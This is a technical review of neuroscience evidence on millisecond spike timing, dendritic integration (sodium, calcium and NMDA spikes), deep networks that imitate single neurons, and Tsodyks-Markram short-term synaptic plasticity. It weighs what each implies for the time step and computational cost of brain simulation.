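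Panzeri and colleagues describe a texture discrimination experiment in which spike times in the touch cortex, measured to the millisecond, were much better than spike counts over tens of milliseconds at predicting whether the animal would choose correctly. In auditory cortex, spike times measured to 10 ms matched animals' average performance across different sounds better than spike counts did.

Other experiments provide evidence against the use of precise spike timing. In one study of the touch cortex, firing rates over several tens of milliseconds matched behaviour better than millisecond timing did. *Neural Responses in the Primary Auditory Cortex of Freely Behaving Cats* reports that spike timing clearly distinguished clicks repeated 12.5 and 16.7 times per second, although the cats had not learned to tell these rates apart. When the cats judged sounds close to their threshold, their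 neurons responded no differently when the cats reacted than when they did not. The timescale over which the brain reads spikes probably depends on the task. An animal may need millisecond timing to distinguish two fine textures but not to tell a smooth surface from a rough one.

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Distinct millisecond-scale click-train patterns evoke discriminable behavioral and neural responses* that humans and rats can distinguish click patterns that differ on a millisecond scale. This result shows that the auditory system as a whole uses fine timing, but it cannot show that the cortex does, because the brainstem could detect the difference and signal it to the cortex as a firing rate.

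Even a strong link between spike timing and choice doesn't show that the timing affects the choice. Alertness, for example, might independently make an animal's spikes more precise and its judgement better. Panzeri and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence is correlational. A better test would shift the spikes of individual neurons during a task while keeping their number the same, but this is very difficult because neighbouring neurons respond to a stimulus at different times. One study did manipulate a group of layer 5 cells that controls how precisely the touch cortex encodes whisker movements, and found that the cells' activity affected how quickly the animals responded in a texture task.

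### Timing in songbirds' motor systems

Timing is easier to test in movement, where the result is a muscle's force or a sound. Tang and colleagues (2014), in *Millisecond-Scale Motor Encoding in a Cortical Vocal Area*, recorded from a region of the songbird brain that corresponds to motor cortex. A bird sings each syllable slightly differently every time, and they tested whether these variations correlated with the number of spikes or with their timing. Far more neurons encoded the variations through spike timing than through spike count, and most of the timing information was at the millisecond scale.

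Srivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Motor control by precisely timed spike patterns*, added a causal test in Bengalese finches by stimulating a breathing muscle with patterns that had the same number of pulses but differed in timing by milliseconds. These differences in timing changed the air pressure in the birds' breathing system, so the muscle responds to the timing of spikes as well as their number.

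This is some of the clearest evidence that fine spike timing affects behaviour, but the causal evidence is limited to muscles and the neurons that drive them. It does not show that one cortical area uses millisecond spike patterns from another. Small birds also control their breathing and song unusually fast, so slower movements may depend less on the timing of single spikes.

### How the brain could know when a stimulus began

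Critics of timing codes have argued that the delay of a spike is useless to an animal that does not know when the stimulus began. An animal can sometimes know when to expect a stimulus because its own movement causes it. When a rat sweeps its whiskers across an object, its motor system can send a copy of the command to the sensory areas, but there is no such signal for an unexpected touch.

*Reading spike timing without a clock* examines whether the neurons' own activity could mark the start of a touch. It uses recordings from 100 neurons in one column of rat whisker cortex to try to identify which of two whiskers had moved, which requires 1 bit of information. Counting the column's spikes in the 50 ms after the movement gave 0.8 bits. Starting the count 500 ms too early, as a brain might if it couldn't tell exactly when the whisker moved, added random background spikes and reduced this to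 0.3 bits.

They then looked for moments when at least 17 of the 100 neurons fired within 5 ms. Such a burst occurred 10 to 15 ms after the column's own whisker moved, but never in background activity or after the other whisker moved. The burst gave the full 1 bit of information even when the search began 500 ms early, and its timing marked the moment of the touch to within milliseconds. Other neurons could then carry information in how long after the burst they spiked.

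Decoding a spike count thus depends more on an outside clock than decoding precise timing does, the reverse of what the critics assumed. The simple test used two whiskers and anaesthetised rats. The researchers had recorded the neurons at different times, but adding realistic correlations between the neurons in a simulation did not change the result.

Auditory cortex may provide a more general time reference for interpreting spikes. In awake primates listening to natural sounds at unpredictable intervals, certain neurons respond to a sound's onset after a short, consistent delay, so their combined activity can serve as a starting signal. Slow cortical rhythms could also divide a long response into sections, within which spike timing carries information.

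A receiver that responds to a burst across many neurons only needs many of them to fire together, regardless of which neuron fires at which millisecond. With such receivers, the brain could tolerate a lot of disorder in individual spikes, as long as the timing of the whole burst stayed intact.

### What a simulation has to reproduce

In a chaotic network, no practical time step can reproduce every spike. Shifting a few spikes by less than 0.05 ms eventually changed the activity of Nolte and colleagues' whole model, and rounding spike times to a 0.1 ms clock causes shifts of the same size. Shorter steps only postpone the divergence. If small differences grow by a factor of 2.7 every 10 ms, a step ten times shorter that made the initial errors ten times smaller would delay the divergence by only 23 ms.

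If someone could restart a living cortex from exactly the same state, random failures at its synapses would soon produce different spikes, but the animal would presumably still recognise the same object and make much the same choices. A simulation therefore has to match the statistics of the brain's activity and what that activity accomplishes, not each spike.

A modeller could check this by running the same model many times with time steps of 1 ms and 0.1 ms, then comparing measures such as the firing rate in each millisecond, the spread of spike times after a stimulus, the synchrony between neurons, and the accuracy of the model's decisions. If the 1 ms runs differed from the 0.1 ms runs no more than the 0.1 ms runs differed from each other, the longer step would be good enough for those measures.

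A coarse time step can cause problems even if neurons tolerate random shifts in spike times, because a simulation's errors are often systematic. For example, a 10 ms step would not distinguish a volley of spikes lasting 2 ms from one lasting 8 ms, which could make neurons fire too often or remove a difference that the animal uses. The largest safe step therefore depends partly on how precisely a receiving neuron's dendrites distinguish inputs that arrive together from those that arrive a few milliseconds apart.

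## How long dendrites integrate: from coincidence detection to NMDA plateaus

A neuron's inputs add up only while their effects last, a period called the integration window. This window can be shorter than 1 ms or longer than 100 ms, depending on where the inputs arrive and which channels they open, and it can vary this much even between parts of the same neuron.

### How background input shortens the membrane time constant

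In a neuron whose dendrites only conduct voltage passively, the membrane time constant sets the integration window. A square centimetre of membrane has a capacitance of about 1 microfarad. If its resistance is 20,000 ohms, then

$$\tau_m = R_m C_m = 20{,}000\ \Omega\,\text{cm}^2 \times 1\ \mu\text{F/cm}^2 = 20\ \text{ms}.$$

A neuron's size doesn't affect its time constant, because a larger cell has more capacitance but proportionally less resistance. In the 1950s, researchers estimated the time constant of mammalian neurons at a few milliseconds. According to *A Brief History of Time (Constants)* (Koch, Rapp and Segev, 1996), better recording techniques raised the estimate to between 20 and 100 ms.

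The time constant also changes with the activity of the network, because every open synaptic channel gives charge another way to cross the membrane. Conductance, $g$, is the inverse of resistance, so $\tau_m = C/g$. Suppose that a neuron has a capacitance of 400 picofarads (pF) and a resting conductance of 20 nanosiemens (nS), which gives a time constant of 20 ms. If 5,000 synapses each receive 2 spikes per second, 10 inputs arrive every millisecond. If each opens 1 nS of conductance for 6 ms, an average of 60 nS is open at any time, and

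$$\tau_m = \frac{400\ \text{pF}}{20\ \text{nS} + 60\ \text{nS}} = 5\ \text{ms}.$$

This fourfold rise in conductance makes the neuron much more sensitive to the timing of its inputs. After 10 ms, 61 per cent of a voltage change remains if the time constant is 20 ms, but only 14 per cent if it is 5 ms.

The effect is smaller if each input opens less conductance or opens it more briefly. In *Signal Delay and Input Synchronization in Passive Dendritic Structures*, Agmon-Snir and Segev (1993) calculated how the same number of background spikes would change the dendritic delay in a cortical neuron. This delay is how much later an input affects the soma if it arrives on a dendrite rather than at the soma. Background activity nearly halved the delay for the far end of the apical dendrite, the long trunk that rises towards the surface of the cortex, but shortened it by only 15 per cent for the basal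 dendrites around the soma.

### Why voltage changes faster in a thin branch

The voltage in a thin dendrite can fall in much less time than the membrane time constant. A 10-micrometre stretch of a branch 1 micrometre thick has a capacitance of about 0.3 pF, less than a thousandth of the whole cell's, so a brief input raises the local voltage sharply. The charge then spreads along the branch, and the voltage drops long before much of the charge has leaked out through the membrane.

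In a long, uniform branch, the voltage at the site of a very brief input falls in proportion to

$$\frac{e^{-t/\tau_m}}{\sqrt{t/\tau_m}}.$$

The exponential describes charge leaking through the membrane, and the square root describes charge spreading along the dendrite. With a time constant of 20 ms, the voltage falls by 70 per cent between 0.1 and 1 ms after the input, whereas the leak alone would reduce it by only about 4 per cent.

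Koch and colleagues measure this speed with the local delay, the time from the midpoint of an input current to the midpoint of the voltage response at the same place. Each midpoint is the average time, weighted by the size of the current or voltage. In a neuron without dendrites, the local delay equals the time constant, but the formula above gives only half that. Koch and colleagues argue that the integration window in a branching tree can be much shorter than the time constant, and that the time constant usually overestimates how slowly a neuron responds.

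However, a fast local response does not make the soma more selective about the timing of its inputs, because once the charge has spread through the cell, the remaining voltage decays with the ordinary time constant. Agmon-Snir and Segev calculated that an input to a basal dendrite affects the soma only about 1.5 ms later than a direct input to the soma would, and that the integration window at the soma is about the same for both. Brief local voltages therefore affect the timing of a neuron's output mainly if channels in the branch respond to them.

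### Sodium spikes and sub-millisecond coincidences

Many dendrites contain sodium channels that open when the voltage rises, like those that generate spikes in the axon. A strong enough input can make these channels produce a brief sodium spike in the dendrite.

William Softky simulated a cortical neuron with such channels in *Sub-millisecond coincidence detection in active dendritic trees* (1994). In its thinnest dendrites, the voltage from a strong, fast input could fall 100 times faster than the membrane time constant, or in about 0.2 ms if the constant is 20 ms. Two inputs would then have to coincide almost exactly to start a sodium spike. Each sodium spike that reached the soma caused a pulse of a few millivolts lasting about a millisecond. Several pulses had to coincide to make the neuron fire, because potassium currents prevented successive pulses from adding up. In one simulation,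 slightly rearranging the inputs determined whether the neuron fired 200 times per second or not at all.

Softky became interested in these channels because he wanted to explain why cortical neurons fire irregularly. In his doctoral thesis, Softky (1993) reported that a detailed model of a cat neuron fired as variably as real cortical neurons only when he added sodium and strong potassium currents to the outer basal dendrites. Shadlen and Newsome (1995) called a later version of the model hand-tuned, and pointed out that it needed strong inhibition to respond only to precise coincidences. The simulations show that a cortical neuron could detect coincidences with sub-millisecond precision, but not that real neurons have the properties this requires.

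Ariav and colleagues found supporting evidence in 2003 in slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. When inputs arrived close together on one basal dendrite, they triggered a sodium spike there, and the neuron's output spike had a jitter of less than a millisecond. When inputs were spread over several dendrites, the timing of the output varied by several milliseconds. The experiment shows that a dendritic spike can make the output precise, but not that the dendrite ignores inputs that arrive a millisecond apart.

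Sodium spikes affect the output of some types of neuron more than others. *Dendritic Na+ spikes enable cortical input to drive action potential output* reports that in CA2, a region of the hippocampus, these spikes travel to the soma, and distant inputs from the cortex cannot make the neuron fire without them. In neighbouring CA1 and in layer 5 of the cortex, they usually fade before they reach the soma. Their effect also depends on the dendrite's position in the cell. *Variable Dendritic Integration in Hippocampal CA3 Pyramidal Neurons* reports that in CA3, another part of the hippocampus, experimenters could detect sodium spikes at the soma from 85 per cent of basal dendrites but only 29 per cent of apical ones.

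Inputs may also have to arrive close together in space. *Two-Photon Uncaging of Glutamate* describes experiments on the main apical dendrite of CA1 neurons. Several inputs produced more than the sum of their separate effects only if they arrived at nearly the same time and within 20 micrometres of each other. When the same inputs were spread over more than 100 micrometres, their effects added linearly. A model that tracks only the total input to a neuron cannot reproduce this difference, however short its time step.

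Active channels can also make a dendrite less selective about the timing of its inputs. In *Role of active dendritic conductances in subthreshold input integration*, Remme and Rinzel (2010) found that channels that amplify voltage changes too small to start a dendritic spike widen the window for detecting coincidences.

### Calcium spikes

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, also have calcium channels in their apical dendrites. In deep layers, these channels can combine inputs that arrive at opposite ends of the cell. As *Spike-timing prediction in cortical neurons with active dendrites* explains, a spike from the soma also travels backwards into the apical dendrite. If it coincides with input there, it can open calcium channels more than 300 micrometres from the soma, and the neuron often fires a burst of spikes.

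A calcium spike in these neurons typically lasts tens of milliseconds in brain slices, but whether it starts can depend on events coinciding within a shorter window. *The Time Window for Generation of Dendritic Spikes* reports that this window differs between cortical layers. A simulation with a 10 ms time step could therefore represent the calcium spike well enough but start it at the wrong times.

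Human cortical neurons have an additional kind of calcium spike. According to *Local processors*, a 2026 review, this spike lets a single branch respond to either of two inputs but not to both together. Adding the inputs and applying a threshold cannot produce this response.

### NMDA spikes and plateaus

The slowest of these dendritic events depend on NMDA receptors. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex have two kinds of receptor for the neurotransmitter glutamate. AMPA receptors open quickly and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay bound to glutamate for much longer, but at the resting voltage magnesium ions block most of their channels until a rise in voltage drives the ions out.

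Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, used a standard formula for this block in a simulated neuron. At a typical magnesium concentration, the fraction of glutamate-bound channels that are free of magnesium is

$$B(V) = \frac{1}{1 + 0.28\,e^{-0.08V}},$$

with the voltage $V$ in millivolts. The fraction is about 1 per cent at −70 mV, 13 per cent at −40 mV and 42 per cent at −20 mV. Current through the open channels raises the voltage, which frees more channels. If enough nearby receptors have bound glutamate, this feedback produces a sudden local rise in voltage known as an NMDA spike. Schiller and colleagues described such spikes in the basal dendrites of cortical neurons in 2000.

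NMDA receptors also allow an input to affect how a dendrite responds to another input tens of milliseconds later. In Beniaguev and colleagues' simulation, the NMDA response decays with a time constant of 70 ms and the AMPA response with one of 3 ms. After 50 ms, about half the NMDA response is still available but almost none of the AMPA response. While the voltage is low, magnesium blocks most of the remaining current, so the earlier input has little visible effect. A later input that raises the voltage can relieve this block and let the current flow.

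Repeated input can turn an NMDA spike into a plateau. *Extrasynaptic Glutamate Receptor Activation as Cellular Bases for Dynamic Range Compression* describes experiments on layer 5 neurons in which electric shocks 20 ms apart stimulated synapses near a basal dendrite. Two shocks produced an NMDA spike that raised the voltage at the soma by 9.3 mV. Five shocks could produce a plateau that raised it by 15.7 mV and lasted 260 ms on average before the voltage suddenly collapsed. The shocks evoked NMDA spikes in 19 of 20 dendrites but plateaus in only 7 of 19.

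A plateau also involves more of the dendrite than an NMDA spike does. *Spiny neurons of amygdala, striatum, and cortex use dendritic plateau potentials* explains that calcium rises mainly near the active synapses during an NMDA spike, but throughout the branch during a plateau.

A plateau can also make the rest of the neuron respond faster. In a study by Gao and colleagues, included in *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019), plateaus spread to the soma, brought it closer to threshold and shortened its membrane time constant. A slow event in one dendrite may therefore make the neuron more sensitive to the timing of inputs elsewhere.

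An NMDA spike can last about 100 ms. *Plasticity of olfactory bulb inputs mediated by dendritic NMDA-spikes* reports that in neurons of the piriform cortex, which processes smells, NMDA spikes raised the voltage at the soma by an average of 27.2 mV, and the area under the voltage curve was about 3,000 mV·ms. Dividing the area by the average rise gives an effective duration of about 110 ms.

| Event in the dendrite | Approximate duration | Preparation |
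|---|---|---|
| Local voltage from one fast input | 0.2 ms | Simulated thin dendrite |
| Sodium spike, seen at the soma | 1 ms | Simulated cortical neuron |
| Calcium spike | Tens of ms | Layer 5 neurons in slices |
| NMDA spike | 110 ms | Piriform cortex neurons in slices |
| NMDA plateau | 260 ms | Layer 5 neurons in slices |

These durations may differ in a living brain, where neurons receive more background input and inhibition than in a slice. Recordings from awake mice confirm that some dendrites combine inputs over long periods. *Sharp-wave ripple doublets induce complex dendritic spikes in parvalbumin interneurons in vivo* reports fast calcium imaging of dendrites in hippocampal inhibitory neurons. When two bursts of network activity occurred within about 150 ms of each other, the dendritic spikes grew 2.5 to 3 times larger and spread to the soma. These spikes involved both NMDA receptors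 and calcium channels, so the result does not establish how long an NMDA plateau lasts in a living cortex.

Dendritic spikes also seem to be common in living animals. Carlsmith cites 2017 recordings by Moore and colleagues in which dendrites produced about five times as many spikes as the soma during deep sleep and ten times as many during exploration.

### Telling apart the order of inputs

A dendrite with a long integration window can still respond to the order of its inputs. In 2010, Branco, Clark and Häusser activated synapses one after another along a single dendrite of a cortical neuron. The soma responded more strongly when the sequence ran from the tip of the dendrite towards the soma than when it ran the other way.

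A passive dendrite has the same preference. Inputs at the tip take longer to affect the soma, so if they arrive first, their effects reach the soma at about the same time as those of later, closer inputs. NMDA receptors strengthen this preference. *Dendritic Discrimination of Temporal Input Sequences (Branco et al. 2010)*, available on ModelDB, simulates a neuron from the rat somatosensory cortex whose sensitivity to input order depends on these receptors. To recognise any sequence, a neuron would also have to learn to prefer inputs that move outwards. *Dendritic heterosynaptic plasticity arises from calcium-based input learning* proposes how changes in synaptic strength could produce this preference.

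The time step a simulation needs depends on which orders it has to distinguish. In one version of the test, nine synapses were active at intervals of 5 ms, so the whole sequence lasted 40 ms. A simulation with a 10 ms step would merge neighbouring inputs but could still distinguish inward from outward sequences. To distinguish all 362,880 possible orders of the nine inputs, it would have to separate inputs 5 ms apart.

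To examine how much of this detail affects the voltage, Beniaguev and colleagues trained a small artificial neural network to imitate the simulated dendrite, then tested both on random orders of the nine inputs. A measure of how consistently the inputs moved in one direction correlated at 0.86 with the peak voltage at the soma, accounting for about 74 per cent of the variation. The network's predictions correlated at 0.99, accounting for 98 per cent. Overall direction therefore explains most of the effect, but the finer order also matters.

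The network needed only four hidden units, the elements between its input and output. One of them responded when prolonged activity near the tip of the dendrite coincided with a precisely timed input closer to the soma. It therefore had a long memory for inputs near the tip and fine temporal resolution for those closer to the soma.

### What a slow event requires of a model

A plateau, like any slowly fading trace, can be simulated with only a stored variable and infrequent updates, but determining whether it starts can require a much shorter step. Suppose a dendrite starts a plateau only if two inputs arrive within 2 ms of each other. A simulation with a 5 ms step treats all inputs within a step as simultaneous. Two inputs 4 ms apart should not start a plateau, but they fall in the same step 20 per cent of the time. When they do, a timing error of a few milliseconds produces a false plateau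 lasting 260 ms.

Some plateaus don't depend on such a narrow coincidence. If a plateau builds up through repeated activation of NMDA receptors, shifting an earlier input by 3 ms changes what remains of its effect by only about 4 per cent. The shift would matter only if the voltage were already close to the point where the feedback becomes self-sustaining. A modeller choosing a time step therefore has to know what starts an event as well as how long it lasts.

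### A deep network that imitates one neuron

Beniaguev and colleagues also trained artificial neural networks to imitate a whole neuron. They first simulated a layer 5 neuron from the rat's touch cortex in detail, dividing its dendrites into 639 compartments. Each compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory synapse, for a total of 1,278 inputs. The networks had to predict the voltage at the soma and whether the neuron would spike in each millisecond.

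With NMDA receptors, a good fit required a network with seven layers of 128 channels each, where a channel is a set of learned filters. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors and increased the input to keep the firing rate about the same, one hidden layer of 128 units predicted spikes equally well.

Carlsmith estimated the cost of the larger network by counting its multiply-adds, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. If each filter covers 35 ms in steps of 1 ms, the first layer and the six later ones together need

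$$1{,}278 \times 35 \times 128 + 6 \times 128 \times 35 \times 128 \approx 9.2 \text{ million}$$

multiply-adds per simulated millisecond. He rounded this to 10 million, or about $2 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP/s for one neuron, which would add up to an enormous figure for a whole brain.

Much of this cost comes from how the network remembers the past. It has no stored state, so at each step it processes a window of recent inputs again. If the window has length $T$, it contains $T/\Delta t$ time bins, and the network processes it $1/\Delta t$ times per second. The cost is therefore proportional to

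$$\frac{T}{\Delta t}\times\frac{1}{\Delta t} = \frac{T}{\Delta t^2}.$$

If the time step were ten times shorter, the network would need a hundred times as many operations. A model that stored the effect of past inputs in a fixed number of variables would need only ten times as many, however long that effect lasted.

Beniaguev and colleagues describe the size of their network as an upper bound, because a smaller one might work with a better design or training method. The first layer also performs many multiplications by zero, because even at the highest activity in the simulation, only about 16 of the 1,278 inputs received a spike per millisecond. Processing only those inputs would reduce the first layer's work from 5.7 million multiply-adds to about 70,000 additions.

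The network also often predicted spikes that did not occur, although its score for predicting spikes was 0.991, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The simulated neuron fired about once per second, so about 999 of every 1,000 milliseconds contained no spike. At the threshold that Beniaguev and colleagues used, the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2 per cent of those milliseconds, or about twice per second. Some of these errors are minor, since a predicted spike that is 1 ms early also counts as wrong.

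Removing NMDA receptors takes away both a long memory and a strong dependence on voltage. The comparison therefore shows that the two together make the neuron harder to imitate, but not how much each contributes.

### Storing the slow state

Later models separate the two contributions more clearly. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, trained a different kind of network on the same simulated neuron. Their model, called ELM, keeps a fading trace of the input at each synapse and has a small set of memory units. Leaving out a scaling factor, each memory unit $m$ changes according to

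$$m_t = e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\,m_{t-1} + \left(1-e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\right)c_t.$$

The time constant $\tau$ determines how long the unit retains information. A small neural network calculates the new contribution $c_t$ from the synaptic traces and the previous values of all the memory units, so the effect of an input can depend on the neuron's current state.

To reach about the same accuracy in predicting spikes, the models needed the following numbers of trainable parameters.

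| Model | Stores its state between steps? | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network | No | About 10 million |
| LSTM, an older type of recurrent network | Yes | 266,000 |
| ELM | Yes | 53,000 |
| ELM with dendritic branches | Yes | 8,000 |

The version with branches first adds up the inputs to each stretch of dendrite, then combines the totals nonlinearly. If it uses each parameter about once per step, it needs roughly 8,000 multiply-adds per simulated millisecond, about a thousandth as many as the original network. Much of the original network's size came from representing the neuron's memory and structure inefficiently, so its size isn't evidence that one neuron has to perform 10 million operations every millisecond.

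The nonlinear part still matters, since predictions became much worse when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer that combines the synaptic inputs. Their model also needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables in most simple neuron models.

Memory units with time constants of about 25 ms worked well, although the simulated NMDA response decays over 70 ms. One likely reason is that the units feed back into the calculation of their new values, so together they can sustain a signal longer than any one of them could.

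These models show that memory can take little computation, but they do not establish that a coarse time step is enough. Spieler and colleagues used 1 ms steps to imitate the neuron. They varied the step only in a separate task, in which a network had to add two spoken digits represented as spikes. ELM's accuracy declined gradually as they widened the bins from 1 to 100 ms, because wide bins discarded information about the timing of the sounds. The LSTM instead performed worst with narrow bins, because it had to carry information across many more steps.

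Imitating a simulated neuron also doesn't show whether the simulation is accurate or which of its properties the brain uses. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) consider it unresolved which biological details a faithful brain model needs. Much simpler model dendrites can reproduce some of the effects. For example, *Introducing the Dendrify framework for incorporating dendrites to spiking neural networks* uses model neurons with a few compartments to test whether inputs from two brain regions trigger output more reliably when they arrive together.

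### Updating different variables at different rates

A program can use a short time step for the fast parts of a neuron and a longer one for the slow parts. The NMDA current shows how to separate them. It is

$$I_{\text{NMDA}} = g_{\max}\,s(t)\,B(V)\,(E-V),$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the maximum conductance, $s$ is the level of receptor activation due to glutamate, and $E$ is the voltage at which the current would stop. The activation $s$ decays over about 70 ms, but the magnesium term $B(V)$ follows the voltage almost immediately. The program can therefore update $s$ every 5 ms while it recalculates $B(V)$ at every short step.

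A spike can arrive between two updates of $s$. If the program adds the spike's contribution only at the end of the 5 ms interval and ignores the decay since the spike, the contribution will be up to 7 per cent too large, and a sudden rise in current will come up to 5 ms late. The program can avoid both errors by updating $s$ when the spike arrives, which combines event-driven and clock-driven simulation.

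The savings can be large. Suppose a neuron model has two fast variables and 20 slow ones. Updating all 22 every 0.1 ms takes 220,000 updates per simulated second. If the program updates the slow variables only every 5 ms, the total falls to

$$2 \times 10{,}000 + 20 \times 200 = 24{,}000.$$

The program can also avoid recalculating dendrites that receive no input. Carlsmith warns that calculating the nonlinear response of 100 or 1,000 parts of a dendrite at every step could raise an estimate of the computation needed 100- or 1,000-fold, if the estimate otherwise counts operations only when spikes arrive. But if a neuron has 1,000 synapses spread over 100 dendritic parts, and each synapse receives one spike per second, then on average only about one part receives new input in each 1 ms step. For the others, the program mostly has to calculate only decay, unless they are close to starting an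 event or already producing one.

A program could also shorten the step only when a dendrite approaches the threshold for a spike. If the soma fires once per second and a dendrite spikes ten times as often, as in the recordings during exploration, there are 10 dendritic spikes per second. Simulating 5 ms around each of them with a 0.1 ms step and the remaining time with a 1 ms step would take 1,450 updates per second, compared with 10,000 for a constant 0.1 ms step. The program would need a reliable way to detect an approaching spike, and it would save fewer updates if the dendrite often came close to threshold without firing.

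## Short-term synaptic dynamics and how often they must be updated

After a few spikes in quick succession, a synapse may respond to the next one much more weakly or more strongly than it would after a rest. These changes, known as short-term plasticity, fade within milliseconds to seconds. A neuron has thousands of synapses, so if a simulation recalculated their strengths at every time step, these updates would make up most of its arithmetic.

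### Depression and facilitation

The end of an axon stores neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. When a spike arrives, calcium flows in and makes some vesicles release their contents. In the usual explanation, given in the documentation of the simulator CARLsim, repeated spikes weaken the synapse (depression) by using up vesicles faster than the cell replaces them, and calcium left over from earlier spikes strengthens it (facilitation) by making release more likely.

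In *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex*, Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2021) measured both effects in slices of mouse and human cortex. They made one neuron fire eight times at a fixed frequency, waited, made it fire four more times, and recorded the responses in the neurons it contacted. Synapses between excitatory neurons mostly depressed, while those from excitatory neurons onto Sst cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, facilitated strongly. In mice, the synapses were still altered 125 ms after a train of spikes at 50 per second but had largely recovered after four seconds.

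Data from Campagnola and colleagues cast doubt, at least in mice, on the usual explanation of synaptic depression, which is that vesicles run out. If they did, an unusually large release should leave fewer for the next spike, so strong responses should tend to precede weak ones. The researchers found little sign of this in mouse synapses and a modest tendency in human ones. They think depression in mice comes mainly from a process that doesn't depend on how much the synapse released, such as calcium channels that temporarily stop opening.

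Human synapses recover much faster than mouse synapses. In *High Bandwidth Synaptic Communication and Frequency Tracking in Human Neocortex*, Testa-Silva, Verhoog and colleagues (2014) recorded from connected pairs of excitatory neurons while one neuron in each pair fired eight times at 30 spikes per second. The human tissue came from operations on patients with tumours or epilepsy.

| Synapses | Eighth response, relative to first | Response 0.5 s later, relative to first | Share of store released by a rested synapse | Recovery time constant |
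|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.38 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 144 ms |
| Adult mouse | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 483 ms |
| Young mouse | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 536 ms |

The human synapses released more per spike than the mouse synapses but also refilled faster, so they depressed about as much during the train. Campagnola and colleagues confirmed the rapid recovery and found it in two other kinds of human connection.

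Not all human tissue behaves this way. *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy* reports that responses mostly grew over ten stimuli delivered at 30 per second. However, these experiments stimulated many fibres at once and measured the combined response in a different layer. Epilepsy alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since about half of Testa-Silva and colleagues' human recordings also came from epilepsy patients.

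### The Tsodyks-Markram model

The standard description of short-term plasticity is a model that Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram published in 1997. *Linear-nonlinear cascades capture synaptic dynamics* explains that they designed it for depressing synapses between cortical neurons and soon extended it to facilitating ones. It has two variables. The first, $x$, is the fraction of the neurotransmitter store that is available, and the second, $u$, is the fraction of the available store that the next spike will release. (Here $u$ is not the membrane voltage.) Between spikes, both return to their resting values:

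$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1-x}{\tau_{\text{rec}}}, \qquad \frac{du}{dt} = \frac{U-u}{\tau_{\text{fac}}}.$$

The recovery time constant $\tau_{\text{rec}}$ sets how quickly the store refills, the facilitation time constant $\tau_{\text{fac}}$ sets how quickly the effect of leftover calcium fades, and $U$ is the fraction that a rested synapse releases. When a spike arrives, the synapse releases an amount $a = ux$, and the variables jump:

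$$x \to x - ux, \qquad u \to u + U(1-u).$$

The response in the receiving neuron is $a$ multiplied by a fixed strength $w$. *Short-term plasticity*, a page in Brian's documentation, warns that the order of these steps matters. If $U$ is 0.5 and a program raises $u$ before calculating the release, a rested synapse releases 0.75 of its store instead of 0.5. Some programs raise $u$ first but let it decay to zero between spikes instead of to $U$, which gives the same releases as the equations above.

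### A depressing synapse at 20 and 40 spikes per second

Suppose a synapse releases half its available store with each spike, recovers with a time constant of 800 ms, and does not facilitate, so $u$ is always 0.5. Spikes arrive regularly at intervals of $T$. After many spikes, the store just before each one settles at the level where refilling exactly replaces what the spike removes:

$$x = \frac{1-e^{-T/\tau_{\text{rec}}}}{1-(1-U)\,e^{-T/\tau_{\text{rec}}}}.$$

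At 20 spikes per second, $T$ is 50 ms and $x$ is 0.114 at steady state, so each spike then releases 0.057 of the full store. The first five spikes release 0.50, 0.27, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.08.

At 40 spikes per second, each spike releases 0.030 of a full store. The total released per second rises from 1.14 to 1.19 full stores, so doubling the firing rate increases the drive on the receiving neuron by only 4.5 per cent. The drive cannot increase much further, because the store refills at most $1/\tau_{\text{rec}}$ = 1.25 times per second.

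The synapse does respond to the change in rate. The first spike after the switch to 40 per second releases 0.043, which at the new rate gives a drive 51 per cent higher than before the switch. After four spikes, or 100 ms, the drive is only 10 per cent above its original level. The receiving neuron therefore gets a brief signal that the rate has risen, but little information about how high it is.

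The total release also depends on when the spikes arrive. A rested synapse releases a total of 1.42 times its full store over five spikes 200 ms apart, but 1.00 times its full store if the spikes are 10 ms apart. A model that only counted spikes would miss this difference. Fine timing matters much less, since shifting one spike by 1 ms at 20 spikes per second changes its release by only about 1 per cent.

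This example is more extreme than many real synapses. With Testa-Silva and colleagues' average values, the same doubling of the rate would raise the drive by 24 per cent at a human synapse and 13 per cent at an adult mouse synapse. They calculated that fast recovery lets a synapse convey about four times as much information at its best firing rate. That rate was 9.1 spikes per second for human synapses and 4.5 for mouse synapses.

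Depression may also be weaker in an active brain than in a slice. *Synaptic depression and slow oscillatory activity in a biophysical network model* cites experiments in which 20 seconds of stimulation at 5, 10 and 20 per second reduced responses in silent slices to 70, 50 and 30 per cent. Doubling the frequency from 10 to 20 per second therefore increased the total drive, the response multiplied by the frequency, by 20 per cent. When the network was active, depression at 5 per second nearly disappeared, probably because ongoing spikes had depressed the synapses before the stimulation began.

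### Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives

Nothing disturbs $x$ and $u$ between spikes, so their equations have an exact solution. If $\Delta$ is the time since the previous spike, the values just before spike $n$ are

$$u_n = U + (1-U)\,u_{n-1}\,e^{-\Delta/\tau_{\text{fac}}},$$

$$x_n = 1-\big[1-(x_{n-1}-u_{n-1}x_{n-1})\big]\,e^{-\Delta/\tau_{\text{rec}}}.$$

A program can therefore update the synapse only when a spike arrives, whether the previous spike came 5 ms or 5 seconds earlier. It has to store only the time of the last spike, $u$, and the value of $x$ left after the last release. NESTML's *tsodyks_synapse*, a ready-made version of the model for the NEST simulator, solves the equations exactly.

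| Calculation at each spike | Additions, subtractions and multiplications | Exponentials |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the last spike | 1 | 0 |
| The two decay factors | 2 | 2 |
| New value of $u$ | 3 | 0 |
| New value of $x$ | 3 | 0 |
| Release $ux$, and what remains of $x$ | 2 | 0 |
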